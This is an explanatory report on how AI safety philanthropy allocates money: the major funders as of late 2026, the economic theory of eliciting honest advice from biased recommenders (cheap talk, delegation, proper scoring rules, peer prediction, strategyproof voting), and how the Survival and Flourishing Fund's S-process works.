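# Mechanisms for allocating philanthropic money to AI safety: how funders seek honest recommendations and how well it works

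## Why funders of AI safety depend on other people's judgement

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists fund much of it, and most of their money comes from a few very wealthy people. These donors seldom know the field well enough to pick projects themselves, so they take advice. Several organisations have built formal systems for collecting that advice and turning it into grants. The best known are the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run since 2019, and Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026 and uses a version of the same method.

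A donor who wants to give away $10 million this year has hundreds of groups to choose from, and reading their applications properly is a lot of work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised SFF in four rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he had a nominal 30 hours for more than 200 applications in 2026, or about nine minutes each. He worked longer than that and still felt "starved for time". A donor who also runs a company would have even less time. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, suggests that donors set aside about 50 hours if they want to choose projects directly, or about 10 if they only choose which advisers to trust. Delegating therefore saves the donor about 40 hours. But the advisers know many of the applicants personally and have their own views about what matters, and the donor has little independent information for checking their recommendations.

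In this report, a *funder* is the person or foundation that pays for the grants and has the final say over them. A *recommender* assesses projects for funders and proposes how much each should get (Lightcone Commons calls this person an evaluator). A *regrantor* receives a budget from a funder and chooses which grants to make from it. A *mechanism* is a set of rules for allocating money based on what participants report. It is *strategyproof* if nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their views. For example, paying each project the average of what two recommenders propose is not strategyproof. If one recommender believes a project deserves $100,000 and expects the other to propose $40,000, they can propose $160,000 to bring the average to $100,000.

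Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. They contribute money or shares irrevocably, take the tax deduction immediately, and propose grants later. Because the charity owns the assets, under US law the donor can only "recommend" a grant, though the charity usually agrees.

### Why honest advice is hard to secure

Funders of AI safety want to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can observe that chance before or after a grant. They rely instead on intermediate signs of success, which are slow to appear. In August 2023 four regrantors at Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. Manifund suggests in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that this may have been the best AI safety grant of its year, because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a research organisation that won $160 million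 from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. This evidence took three years to arrive, and it rests on another funder's opinion. If Manifund and Coefficient Giving misjudge the research in the same way, the larger grant will wrongly seem to confirm that the first was a good one.

Funders also learn little about an adviser's judgement from failed grants. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors, expects most grants from its new AI fund to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. If one grant in ten succeeds, an adviser with sound judgement will still see ten failures in a row about 35 percent of the time, so a funder who drops advisers after a bad run will drop many good ones.

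The field is also small. Nate Soares, one of twelve recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received a recommended $1.607 million in that round. A group of recommenders that did not include Soares accounted for $1.561 million of this, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Still, an outsider would want to know how colleagues in a small field treat one another's organisations, and SFF publishes its figures by group, without individual names. Some people disclose their ties. Lauren Mangla, in a public note on a $50,000 donation to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, mentioned that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects (Manifund, *Where regrantors give*).

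Barring everyone with such ties would lose the knowledge that makes their advice useful. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), until 2026 one of the main sources of small grants, deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. Strict rules can also hurt applicants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a small-grants programme, not limited to AI, that funded 42 of 654 applications. The organiser turned down some good ideas because of complicated conflicts of interest, and others because they could not be evaluated deeply enough.

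Recommenders also differ in what they value. In 2025, SFF divided its recommenders into a main group and two smaller groups, one with a special interest in freedom and the other in fairness. The main group proposed $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, and the freedom group proposed $1.002 million. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the main group proposed $1.423 million and the fairness group proposed nothing. A funder cannot tell from these numbers whether one group knew something the others had missed, cared about different things, or left a project to colleagues who had already covered it. Recommendations mix facts with the recommender's values, so funders cannot apply their own values to the facts alone. A recommender who wants to move money towards a favourite cause can also present a preference as a finding.

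In ordinary markets, prices help separate good products from bad ones. Customers stop buying a bad product, and others can treat the seller's losses as a warning. Donors pay for work that benefits someone else, so they can't judge it by whether customers return. Applicants have good reason to pitch themselves aggressively, as Habryka observes in the launch post for Lightcone Commons, and outsiders often cannot tell how much more money an organisation could use well. A large budget shows that a group can raise funds, which may be due to good work or good pitching.

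### The institutions in late 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates the giving of thirteen funders as of 1 November. The estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but they are often best guesses, and a grant from one funder to another can be counted twice. The table lists the institutions that matter most for what follows, with two others for scale.

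| Institution | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who judges the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its own staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Staff who advise large donors |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 (opened July 2026) | $45m | Part-time evaluators |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Regrantors and other users of the platform |
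| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m (as LTFF) | $4m | A small full-time team |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives mainly the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It employs staff to judge grants. Manifund puts the number working on AI safety at about 75, and they usually find grants through their own research. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will probably commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. In 2025 the organisation also directed more than $200 million from donors outside Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation,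 according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a much smaller permanent staff and brings in recommenders for each round. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The first round, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2026 Main Round recommended $63.13 million to 114 organisations, more than the $20–40 million SFF had estimated for all its rounds that year. Much of the growth came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and contributed $29.03 million alongside Tallinn's $34.10 million.

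Both men also fund Lightcone Commons, so the institutions outnumber the fortunes behind them. Habryka at first expected $15–25 million for the opening round, but the estimate has since risen to about $45 million. The platform had published no results by 1 November. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, under Caleb Parikh, is one of the smaller contributors, with about $2 million. Manifund's regranting programme is smaller still, with thirteen regrantors giving away $2 million in 2025, often in grants of a few thousand dollars.

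Two funds that took money from the general public closed in 2026. The LTFF, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 each. Parikh, who also led that fund, wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it closed because the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and because the unusual grants that most excited Parikh, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal and reputational risk for CEA. Parikh also doubts that the field's main shortage is evaluation time, and would rather see more people who can notice neglected ideas. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says staff time is the main limit on its own growth.

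About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money is going to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more is seed funding for its successor at CEA, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has a new team, led by Lowe Lundin, and plans to make most of its grants below $150,000. It took a new name because, in Parikh's view, the LTFF's record belonged to particular people.

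Longview Philanthropy, an advisory firm for large donors, closed its Emerging Challenges Fund because running a public fund took sustained attention that the firm preferred to give to major donors. According to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, the fund granted just over $3.5 million in four years, from more than 2,000 donors, whereas the firm has aimed to move $200 million in 2026 alone.

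The closures leave small donors with fewer vetted advisers. Giving What We Can, a charity that evaluates funds on donors' behalf, had relied on these two for its own fund on catastrophic risks. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the charity's researchers approached eight candidates for evaluation that year and found one ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy.

### The money still to come

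Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the company's employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock to charity, which would draw about $53 billion in matching gifts from the company. About half the staff take part. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If current staff made all the pledges, the average would be nearly $9 million per participant before matching, though the real amounts are surely very uneven. Donors with $10 million to give may soon be common.

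The money will arrive gradually. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and shares in donor-advised funds may stay there longer because those funds have no annual payout requirement. The seven founders have promised 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

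Estimates of yearly giving from new AI wealth depend heavily on the share that donors are assumed to give each year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated $37 billion a year. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* shows that this figure assumes $370 billion of charitable assets, with donors spending 10 percent each year. A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $5.6 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the lower rate is a share of people's wealth and the higher one is a share of assets already meant for charity. Ransohoff also valued Anthropic at $900 billion, well below its price on listing. AI safety will have to compete with global health, animal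 welfare and other causes for the money, but a third of even the low figure would match everything the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

Some of the new donors know AI safety well. Manifund counts employees of AI companies among its best regrantors and now wants them to pay for part of their own budgets. But their money may compromise the independence of grantees who study or criticise the companies that made the donors rich. The Astralis Foundation, another funder, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their staff. Mowshowitz expects most of the new donors to be very busy people with expertise in other subjects. He expects the wise ones to fear that once they start giving, they will no longer be able to have normal friendships and conversations. He predicts that, left to themselves, the new donors will put a lot of money into safe choices that an outsider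 can check quickly, and often hold on to the rest for years.

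## When honest advice can be rewarded: the theory

Economists have studied problems like the donor's since the 1970s, usually with an investor or a manager in the donor's place. How much a funder can learn from an adviser with a stake in the decision depends largely on how far their aims differ and on whether anyone later finds out how the project went.

Suppose a funder is considering a grant of between $0 and $1 million to one project. Let *x* be the amount, in millions of dollars, that the funder would choose with full information. The funder regards every value of *x* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A recommender knows *x* but would like the project to get *x* + *b*, perhaps because they are friends with the founder or care more than the funder does about that line of research. If the bias *b* is 0.05, the recommender always wants the project to get $50,000 more than the funder would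 want to give. Each of them measures the harm from a wrong grant as the square of its distance from their own ideal amount.

### Advice without payment

Economists call advice *cheap talk* when it is free to give and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such advice. Exact figures are not credible when the recommender wants a larger grant than the funder would choose. For example, a recommender might know that $400,000 would best serve the funder's goals but want the grant to be $50,000 larger. If the funder took reports at face value, the recommender would report $450,000. If the funder expected this and subtracted $50,000, the recommender would report $500,000 instead, and could offset any larger correction in the same way.

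Vaguer messages can be credible, because exaggerating then means jumping a whole category, which may overshoot even what the recommender wants. Suppose the recommender says only which of several ranges *x* falls in, and the funder grants the midpoint of that range. A recommender whose project sits exactly on the cut-off *x*ᵢ must be indifferent between the range below and the range above, or those close to the cut-off would misreport. Their ideal grant therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

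*x*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [(*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ)/2 + (*x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives *x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*, so each range must be 4*b* = 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three ranges fill the scale if the lowest is about 0.133 wide, which puts the cut-offs at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges do not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, they would need a total width of 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

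| Message | Right amount lies between | Funder grants |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $0 and $133,000 | $67,000 |
| Medium | $133,000 and $467,000 | $300,000 |
| Large | $467,000 and $1,000,000 | $733,000 |

With a bias of only $50,000, an expert who knows exactly how much the funder should grant can credibly say only which of three ranges the amount falls in, and the ranges are widest where the most money is at stake. With *n* ranges, the funder's expected squared error is 1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3, or 0.0159 in this case, which corresponds to a typical error of about $126,000. Without any advice, the funder would grant $500,000 and make a typical error of $289,000. Once the bias reaches $250,000 (*b* = 0.25), the funder learns nothing from the expert.

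The recommender does not gain from this. The funder allows for the bias, so grants are right on average. Wolitzky's teaching notes on cheap talk, *Lecture 4* (2024), show that the recommender's expected loss equals the funder's plus *b*². Both would be better off if the recommender could credibly promise to be exact.

A funder and a recommender can do a little better by communicating in a more complicated way. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that random errors in the channel help at almost every level of bias. It recounts an older example in which a message travels by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender uses the pigeon in one situation and stays silent in the other. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether one was sent, and this ambiguity can make the sender willing to communicate when a reliable channel would not. A mediator who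 garbles messages in the right way can do the same for a funder and a recommender. But the gain is tiny at a bias of *b* = 0.05, where the lowest possible loss is 0.0158, according to the bound *b*(1 − *b*)/3 that Maria Goltsman and colleagues derived for mediators.

Comparisons between projects can be more credible than praise for one of them. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. A recommender is in the same position if they want the funder to support either of two projects and don't mind which. Suppose the values of the two projects and of the funder's best alternative are independent draws between 0 and 1. The recommender can then credibly say which project is better, which raises the chance of a grant from 1/2 to 2/3. Calling both projects excellent has no effect, because the recommender would say so anyway. However, a recommender who privately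 prefers one project, even slightly, may name it regardless of which is better. Wolitzky regards it as an open question how well such results hold when recommenders have such preferences.

A second recommender can also help if both know *x*. The funder can ask them separately and, if their answers differ, choose an outcome both would hate, such as no grant. Neither can then gain by lying if the other is honest. But real recommenders see different evidence and often disagree honestly, so the funder would punish them for honest advice. Two recommenders with the same bias could also agree beforehand to add the same $50,000 to *x*.

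So far we have assumed that the funder understands the recommender's incentives. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, considers what happens when some listeners simply follow the advice. If a recommender addresses many funders at once and a fraction *p* of them are sophisticated, there is an equilibrium in which the recommender reports *x* + *b*/(1 − *p*). The recommender exaggerates by $100,000 if half of the funders are naive, and by $500,000 if only one in ten is, because with fewer funders to sway, the recommender has to sway each one further. The sophisticated funders subtract the exaggeration and learn *x* exactly, at the expense of the naive ones. Nobody would expect exaggeration on that scale in practice, but the result suggests that inexperienced donors have reason to worry about advice written for a mixed audience.

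All these results assume that lying is undetectable and carries no penalty. At the other extreme, an adviser can withhold facts but not falsify them. A funder who knows that the adviser has seen a project's accounts can then treat silence about them as bad news, which pushes the adviser to disclose all but the worst accounts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where lying is possible but carries a penalty. Most grant advice probably falls there, because a funder can check a group's bank balance and publications much more easily than a claim that its research agenda is promising.

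### Handing over the decision

The funder could also let the recommender set the grant, which would then always be $50,000 too high, for a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of the 0.0159 that the funder loses by listening and then deciding. Under delegation, each grant includes the recommender's full bias, but it also reflects everything they know. Ottaviani shows that in this model delegation is better for the funder whenever cheap talk conveys any information.

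If the recommender may choose any grant up to $950,000, the expected error falls slightly, to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.0023. The cap affects only the projects that deserve the largest grants, where the recommender would otherwise choose more than $950,000.

When *b* is between 0.25 and 1/(2√3), about 0.289, the recommender cannot say anything credible, but the funder still does better by delegating the decision than by deciding alone. Above 0.289, the funder does better to ignore the recommender and grant $500,000 every time. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the funder's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the funder worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A recommender who expects to be second-guessed has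 a reason to shade the advice again.

But these findings depend on the funder choosing how much to give. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied decisions with only two options and found that asking for advice and delegating the decision lead to the same outcome whenever the advice is informative. When it is not, the funder does better to keep control. Suppose that 40 percent of projects are good, and that the funder gains 1 from funding a good project and loses 1 from funding a bad one. Without advice, the funder rejects everything and gets 0. The recommender sees a signal *s* between 0 and 1, with density 2*s* for good projects and 2(1 − *s*) for bad ones. A funder who saw the signal would accept projects above 0.6 and gain 0.16 on average. A recommender who values a good project at 1.5 instead of 1 recommends funding above 0.5. Because there are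 only two options, this small bias changes the decision only for borderline projects, those with signals between 0.5 and 0.6, and a funder who always follows the advice still gains 0.15. In this example, the funder should keep following the advice until the recommender values good projects more than six times as highly as the funder does.

Funders have other reasons to keep the decision. Garfagnini and colleagues show that a funder who has private information does better to combine it with the adviser's recommendation than to hand over control. They also point out that in the earlier model, listening to the adviser and then deciding beats delegation when the funder is unsure about the adviser's bias. Later work found that when the adviser sees only part of what matters, either approach can be better, even if the bias is small.

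### Paying for accurate forecasts

If somebody will later observe the result, the funder can pay for accuracy. A *scoring rule* sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and what happens. The rule is *proper* if honesty maximises the forecaster's expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every dishonest forecast has a lower expected payment. A flat fee of $5 is proper, since lying gains nothing, but it gives the forecaster no financial reason to be honest.

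Under the *quadratic score*, a recommender who reports a probability *r* of success gets 2*r* − *r*² − (1 − *r*)² if the project succeeds and 2(1 − *r*) − *r*² − (1 − *r*)² if it fails. A recommender who believes the probability is *q* loses 2(*r* − *q*)² in expected score by reporting *r* instead. For example, someone who believes 30 percent expects a score of 0.58 from reporting 30 percent and 0.40 from reporting 60 percent. Paying recommenders the probability they gave to the actual outcome would not encourage honest reports, because anyone who believed 30 percent would do best to report zero.

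For every proper rule, a graph of the expected score from honest forecasting against the forecaster's belief is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. The expected score from any fixed report is a straight line that touches this curve at the belief the report expresses. The line never rises above the curve, so reporting some other belief can't raise the expected score. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches.

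The guarantee fails when the forecast determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with investments in solar and wind power, and the same numbers apply to grants. Recommenders forecast in turn, and the funder pays each one for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives Project A a 2/3 chance of success and Project B a 2/5 chance. The last recommender agrees about B but believes A's chance is only 1/3. The funder will support whichever project looks likelier to succeed and cancel all payments for forecasts about the other. If the recommender reports honestly, the funder chooses B, and the recommender earns nothing because they did not improve B's forecast. If they instead claim that B is hopeless while reporting 1/3 for A, the funder chooses A, the project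 they believe is worse, and they expect to earn 2/9 for correcting its forecast.

A single adviser can cheat more simply. Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Decision Scoring Rules* that an adviser who earns a quadratic score for predicting the result of their own recommendation will favor options whose results are easy to predict. A project with an even chance of success gives an expected score of 0.5, and one that is certain to fail gives 1. Most AI safety grants are long shots, so this would be a very bad incentive.

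Chen and colleagues restore honesty by making the funder choose partly at random. The funder gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the recommender's score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. An unlikely option rarely counts, but counts heavily when it does, and the two effects cancel out. In the example, an honest recommender expects 2/9 for the correction to A whatever the funder's probabilities are. A recommender who called B hopeless would now lose an expected 0.32 on B, for a net loss of about 0.10.

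Their theorem covers every possible scheme of this kind. Let *F* be the forecast being scored, a table with a row for each option and a column for each outcome. Let *R*(*a*) be the probability with which the funder takes option *a*, and let *o* be the outcome. A decision rule and a scoring rule form a *strictly proper pair* if the expected score does not depend on the funder's probabilities and only honesty maximises it. This holds if and only if the decision rule always gives every option a positive probability and there is a strictly convex function *G*, with a subgradient *G*′ (a slope) at every forecast, such that the score is

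*G*(*F*) − *G*′(*F*)·*F* + *G*′(*F*)[*a*, *o*] / *R*(*a*)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. For a single forecaster, the requirement on the probabilities is very slightly weaker. The funder may rule out an option after some forecasts, but arbitrarily close to each of these lies a forecast after which every option must have a chance.

The random choices can be rare, but the payments then have to be very large. If the funder takes an option one time in a thousand, the score for it must be a thousand times larger. The funder also has to make the chosen grant even if every forecaster has just called it a mistake, and recommenders have to believe in advance that the funder will. In AI safety, some rejected proposals may be harmful, so even a small chance of funding them could be unacceptable.

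Another fix is to score forecasts of something the decision does not affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes forecasting an observable proxy for each option's consequences, so that the funder can simply choose the best option. For example, a funder could ask for forecasts of what an outside panel will think of each applicant's existing work, then have the panel judge every applicant, funded or not. The method works only as well as the panel's opinion predicts the value of the next grant. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random decisions, proxies and several other fixes as interchangeable ways to get an outcome that does not depend on the advice.

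### Giving the adviser a share

Oesterheld and Conitzer's model avoids randomising. An adviser recommends one option and predicts its result, the funder always follows the recommendation, and payment depends on the prediction and the result. They call a payment rule proper if the adviser can never do better than to recommend the option that is best for the funder and predict its result honestly.

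They first prove a limit on what the funder can learn. Suppose two predictions for the recommended project have the same expected value to the funder, strictly between the worst and best possible. Under any proper rule, an adviser who believes one prediction but reports the other expects the same payment as for the truth, provided the report gives a positive probability to everything the adviser thinks possible. So besides the recommendation itself, the funder can reward honesty only about the project's expected value, and no proper rule can give a strict incentive to reveal how risky the project is.

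They then describe all the proper rules. If the funder has no private evidence, and apart from degenerate cases, a rule is proper if and only if the payment has the form

*f*(*m*)(*y* − *m*) + *H*(*m*)

Here *m* is the expected value the adviser reported, *y* is the value the funder actually got, *H* is a convex function, and *f* is its slope (more precisely, a subgradient), which is never negative. The payment rises with *y* at the rate *f*(*m*), so the adviser in effect holds *f*(*m*) shares in the project. If *f*(*m*) is always positive, only an optimal recommendation maximises the expected payment.

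The simplest useful case has *f*(*m*) = *m*, which makes the payment *my* − *m*²/2. This works as if the funder sold shares at a price that starts at zero and rises with each purchase, and the adviser kept buying until the price reached what they thought a share was worth. An adviser who expects a project to be worth 0.6 buys 0.6 shares and expects a profit of 0.18. Overstating the project's value as 0.9 would lower the expected profit to 0.135. Recommending another project they expect to be worth 0.4 would yield an expected profit of at most 0.08.

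Several advisers can take part on similar terms, but generally none may profit if the project goes badly. A prediction market, where people trade on what will happen, rewards those who move the price towards the truth. By contrast, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a funder who pays for recommendations cannot generally reward advisers by how much they changed the funder's mind, and has to pay even those whose evidence turned out to be useless. There are exceptions when the advisers know different kinds of things. If one can identify the best project and the other can only predict results, the funder can give the first a share and pay the second according to an ordinary quadratic score.

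The theorem assumes that advisers care only about their payment. If a recommender privately values a grant to Project A at $20,000, but the funder would judge Project B to do $1 million more good, the recommender needs a share of more than 2 percent to prefer B. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows how to offset such a stake when the result can be observed whatever the funder decides. The funder pays an ordinary proper score minus whatever the adviser gains personally from the decision, so the recommender would get $20,000 less whenever Project A received the grant. Boutilier proves that every proper scheme has this form. The funder must therefore know the size of the stake, which people with a conflict of interest have reason to understate. With only a rough estimate, the funder can limit how far the adviser will distort the forecast but cannot rule out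 distortion.

### Paying for agreement when nobody sees the result

Often nobody learns whether a grant was a good idea. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, therefore scores a reviewer's report against another reviewer's report instead of the grant's result. Suppose half of all projects are strong, and a careful reviewer gets a favourable impression of 80 percent of strong projects and 30 percent of weak ones. A reviewer should then expect a 66 percent chance that a second reviewer has a favourable impression if their own is favourable, and a 41 percent chance if their own is unfavourable. The funder asks each reviewer for their impression, converts it into the matching prediction, and uses a quadratic rule to score that prediction against a second reviewer's report. If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a favourable impression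 expects a score of 0.55 for reporting it and 0.43 for reporting an unfavourable one.

But honesty is only one of the equilibria. If both reviewers collude by calling every project favourable without reading anything, each earns a score of 0.77, while honest reviewers average 0.54. Neither would gain by becoming honest alone.

In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, each panel member gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it. An opinion earns the logarithm of its actual frequency divided by the geometric average of its predicted frequencies, so the funder pays more for opinions that are more common than predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. People tend to treat their own view as evidence about what others think, so people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than those who don't. In the example, 80 percent of a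 large panel will like a strong project, while the average prediction will be about 60 percent. Honesty is an equilibrium if the panel is large, its members start from the same prior beliefs, and those with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else. Unlike the original form of peer prediction, the method doesn't require the funder to know the probabilities, but it still has uninformative equilibria.

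Later designs stopped rewarding reviewers for agreeing without evaluating the projects. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced a scheme in 2013 in which reviewers judge many projects. The funder pays them based on how often they agree about the same project, minus how often their reports match across different projects. Two reviewers who always answer "favourable" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Two honest reviewers in the example agree 63 percent of the time about the same project and 50.5 percent of the time across projects, for a net reward of 0.125.

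Yet the reviewers could earn more by both reporting something easy to see, such as whether the founder used to work at a famous laboratory. If half of the founders did, the reviewers' reports would always match on the same project and match half the time across different projects, which gives them 0.5. These schemes pay for information that reviewers share, and reviewers can agree much more easily on a founder's employment history than on the founder's research. A reviewer who reports something that everybody else missed will tend to lose money.

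### Combining what several recommenders want

Recommenders may share all their evidence and still want different grants. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to such disagreements. It covers rules that select one outcome from people's reported rankings without using chance, when at least three outcomes can win and people may hold any ranking. If such a rule is strategyproof, so that no one can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, then one person is a dictator whose favourite among the possible outcomes always wins.

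Suppose five recommenders vote on which of three projects gets a grant, with ties settled alphabetically. Two of them favour A and two favour B. The fifth prefers C, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A wins. The fifth recommender does better by voting for B, which then wins. The theorem implies that any other voting system will also sometimes reward a dishonest vote, unless it makes someone a dictator.

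Several mechanisms avoid this problem, each by relaxing one of the conditions. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two possible outcomes, such as funding a project or rejecting it. If the funder picks one recommender at random and follows that person's choice, nobody gains by lying, though the result may be eccentric. Payments between participants can also remove the incentive to lie if everyone values money in the same simple way.

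The most useful exception applies when each recommender has an ideal grant for a project and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Choosing the median proposal is then strategyproof, meaning that no recommender can get a result they prefer by misstating their ideal. If three recommenders propose $100,000, $250,000 and $900,000, the project gets $250,000. The third could ask for $5 million without changing the grant, and could change it only by proposing less than $250,000, which would move it further from their ideal. If the funder used the average instead, the third recommender could bring the grant closer to $900,000 by exaggerating.

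This works for one project at a time. Dividing a fixed budget among three or more projects involves at least two dimensions, since more for one means less for some combination of the others. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that for public goods in two or more dimensions, dictatorship is again the only strategyproof rule, even when preferences are continuous and convex. Under narrower assumptions about what people want, other rules can be strategyproof, including some for shared donations. *Settling the Score* (2023), which compares rules for dividing a budget, points out that other properties may matter just as much. A rule that nobody can manipulate is of little use to a funder if it ignores most of what the recommenders know.

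### Which assumptions AI safety grantmaking meets

Unlike the investors in these models, funders of AI safety can look for recommenders who already share their aims. If the remaining bias is small, funders lose little by delegating. But they cannot observe the bias directly, and it may be large. If even a third of the $990,000 gap between two groups' proposals for PIBBSS in 2025 came from different aims, the bias would be about 0.33 on the scale of the running example, which is too large for delegation to be worthwhile.

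Grantmaking also mixes two kinds of decision that the theory treats separately. A funder with 200 applications first rejects most of them, and advice should work about as well as delegation for that step. Setting the amounts for the rest is closer to the model in which delegation works better. The cheap-talk model's assumption of a one-off encounter is less realistic, since many recommenders return each year and have a reputation to protect.

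An ordinary scoring rule or a share in the outcome can directly reward advice only about results that somebody can observe, and nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe. Funders can observe whether a group hired the people it planned to, or whether its findings held up, and could pay for forecasts of these things. But a recommender with a share in the measurable part of a project's value would have reason to favour projects whose value is easy to measure.

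Peer prediction doesn't need observed results, so it suits AI safety grants better than methods that do, but its assumptions about the participants fit less well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders, a small panel for the Bayesian truth serum. AI safety specialists also disagree about basic questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, so they don't share the starting beliefs that the method assumes. Many know one another, which makes it easy to coordinate their answers.

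By contrast, nearly all the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem hold. There are many ways to divide the money, recommenders' preferences vary widely, and funders generally avoid lotteries. Any mechanism that combines several recommenders' wishes will therefore probably give at least one of them a chance to gain by misreporting. The theorem doesn't show how often such chances arise or how much they harm the funder. To exploit one, a recommender usually needs a fair idea of what the others will report.

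## How the S-process turns opinions into grants

Recommenders in the S-process draw a *marginal value function* for each applicant, rather than voting or proposing a grant size. This is a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how far it trusts each of them with more money. Software then simulates the recommenders spending the funder's money a little at a time, and each project's total is its proposed grant. The name is short for "simulation process", since participants can see the results of a different budget or division of trust before any money moves. According to Lightcone Commons, SFF and an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, have distributed more than $100 million in total with this technology.

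### Who takes part

For a 2021 round that gave away $9.6 million, Jaan Tallinn listed people likely to be good recommenders and asked whether they were willing. Tallinn then chose the final group partly at random and partly by rules of thumb, such as mixing outlooks and combining new members with returning ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) still draws up the list with its funders. Because the group changes every round, SFF asks past grantees to apply again and warns that another group may see their work differently.

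Applicants fill in a form that is open all year. Charities can apply from any country except those that SFF regards as adversarial to the US. Companies can apply too, mainly from the US, UK, Canada and Australia, and may receive an investment instead of a grant. Independent researchers need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money for them. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a *speculation grant*, a fast grant that one trusted person can approve before the round. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A recommender can let in an applicant without one, but seldom does.

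Recommenders read the list of applicants and declare their conflicts of interest. In 2021 the group voted on these conflicts at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation, but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund the organisation. The ban usually does little harm to a popular applicant, because any other recommender can fund the whole grant. The conflicted recommender also keeps some influence, since their answers may persuade another recommender to fund the organisation. The first meeting also covered the goal of the round, which was long-term survival and flourishing as the funders understood it. Tallinn was available to answer questions about this goal, which may have brought the recommenders' aims closer to the funder's.

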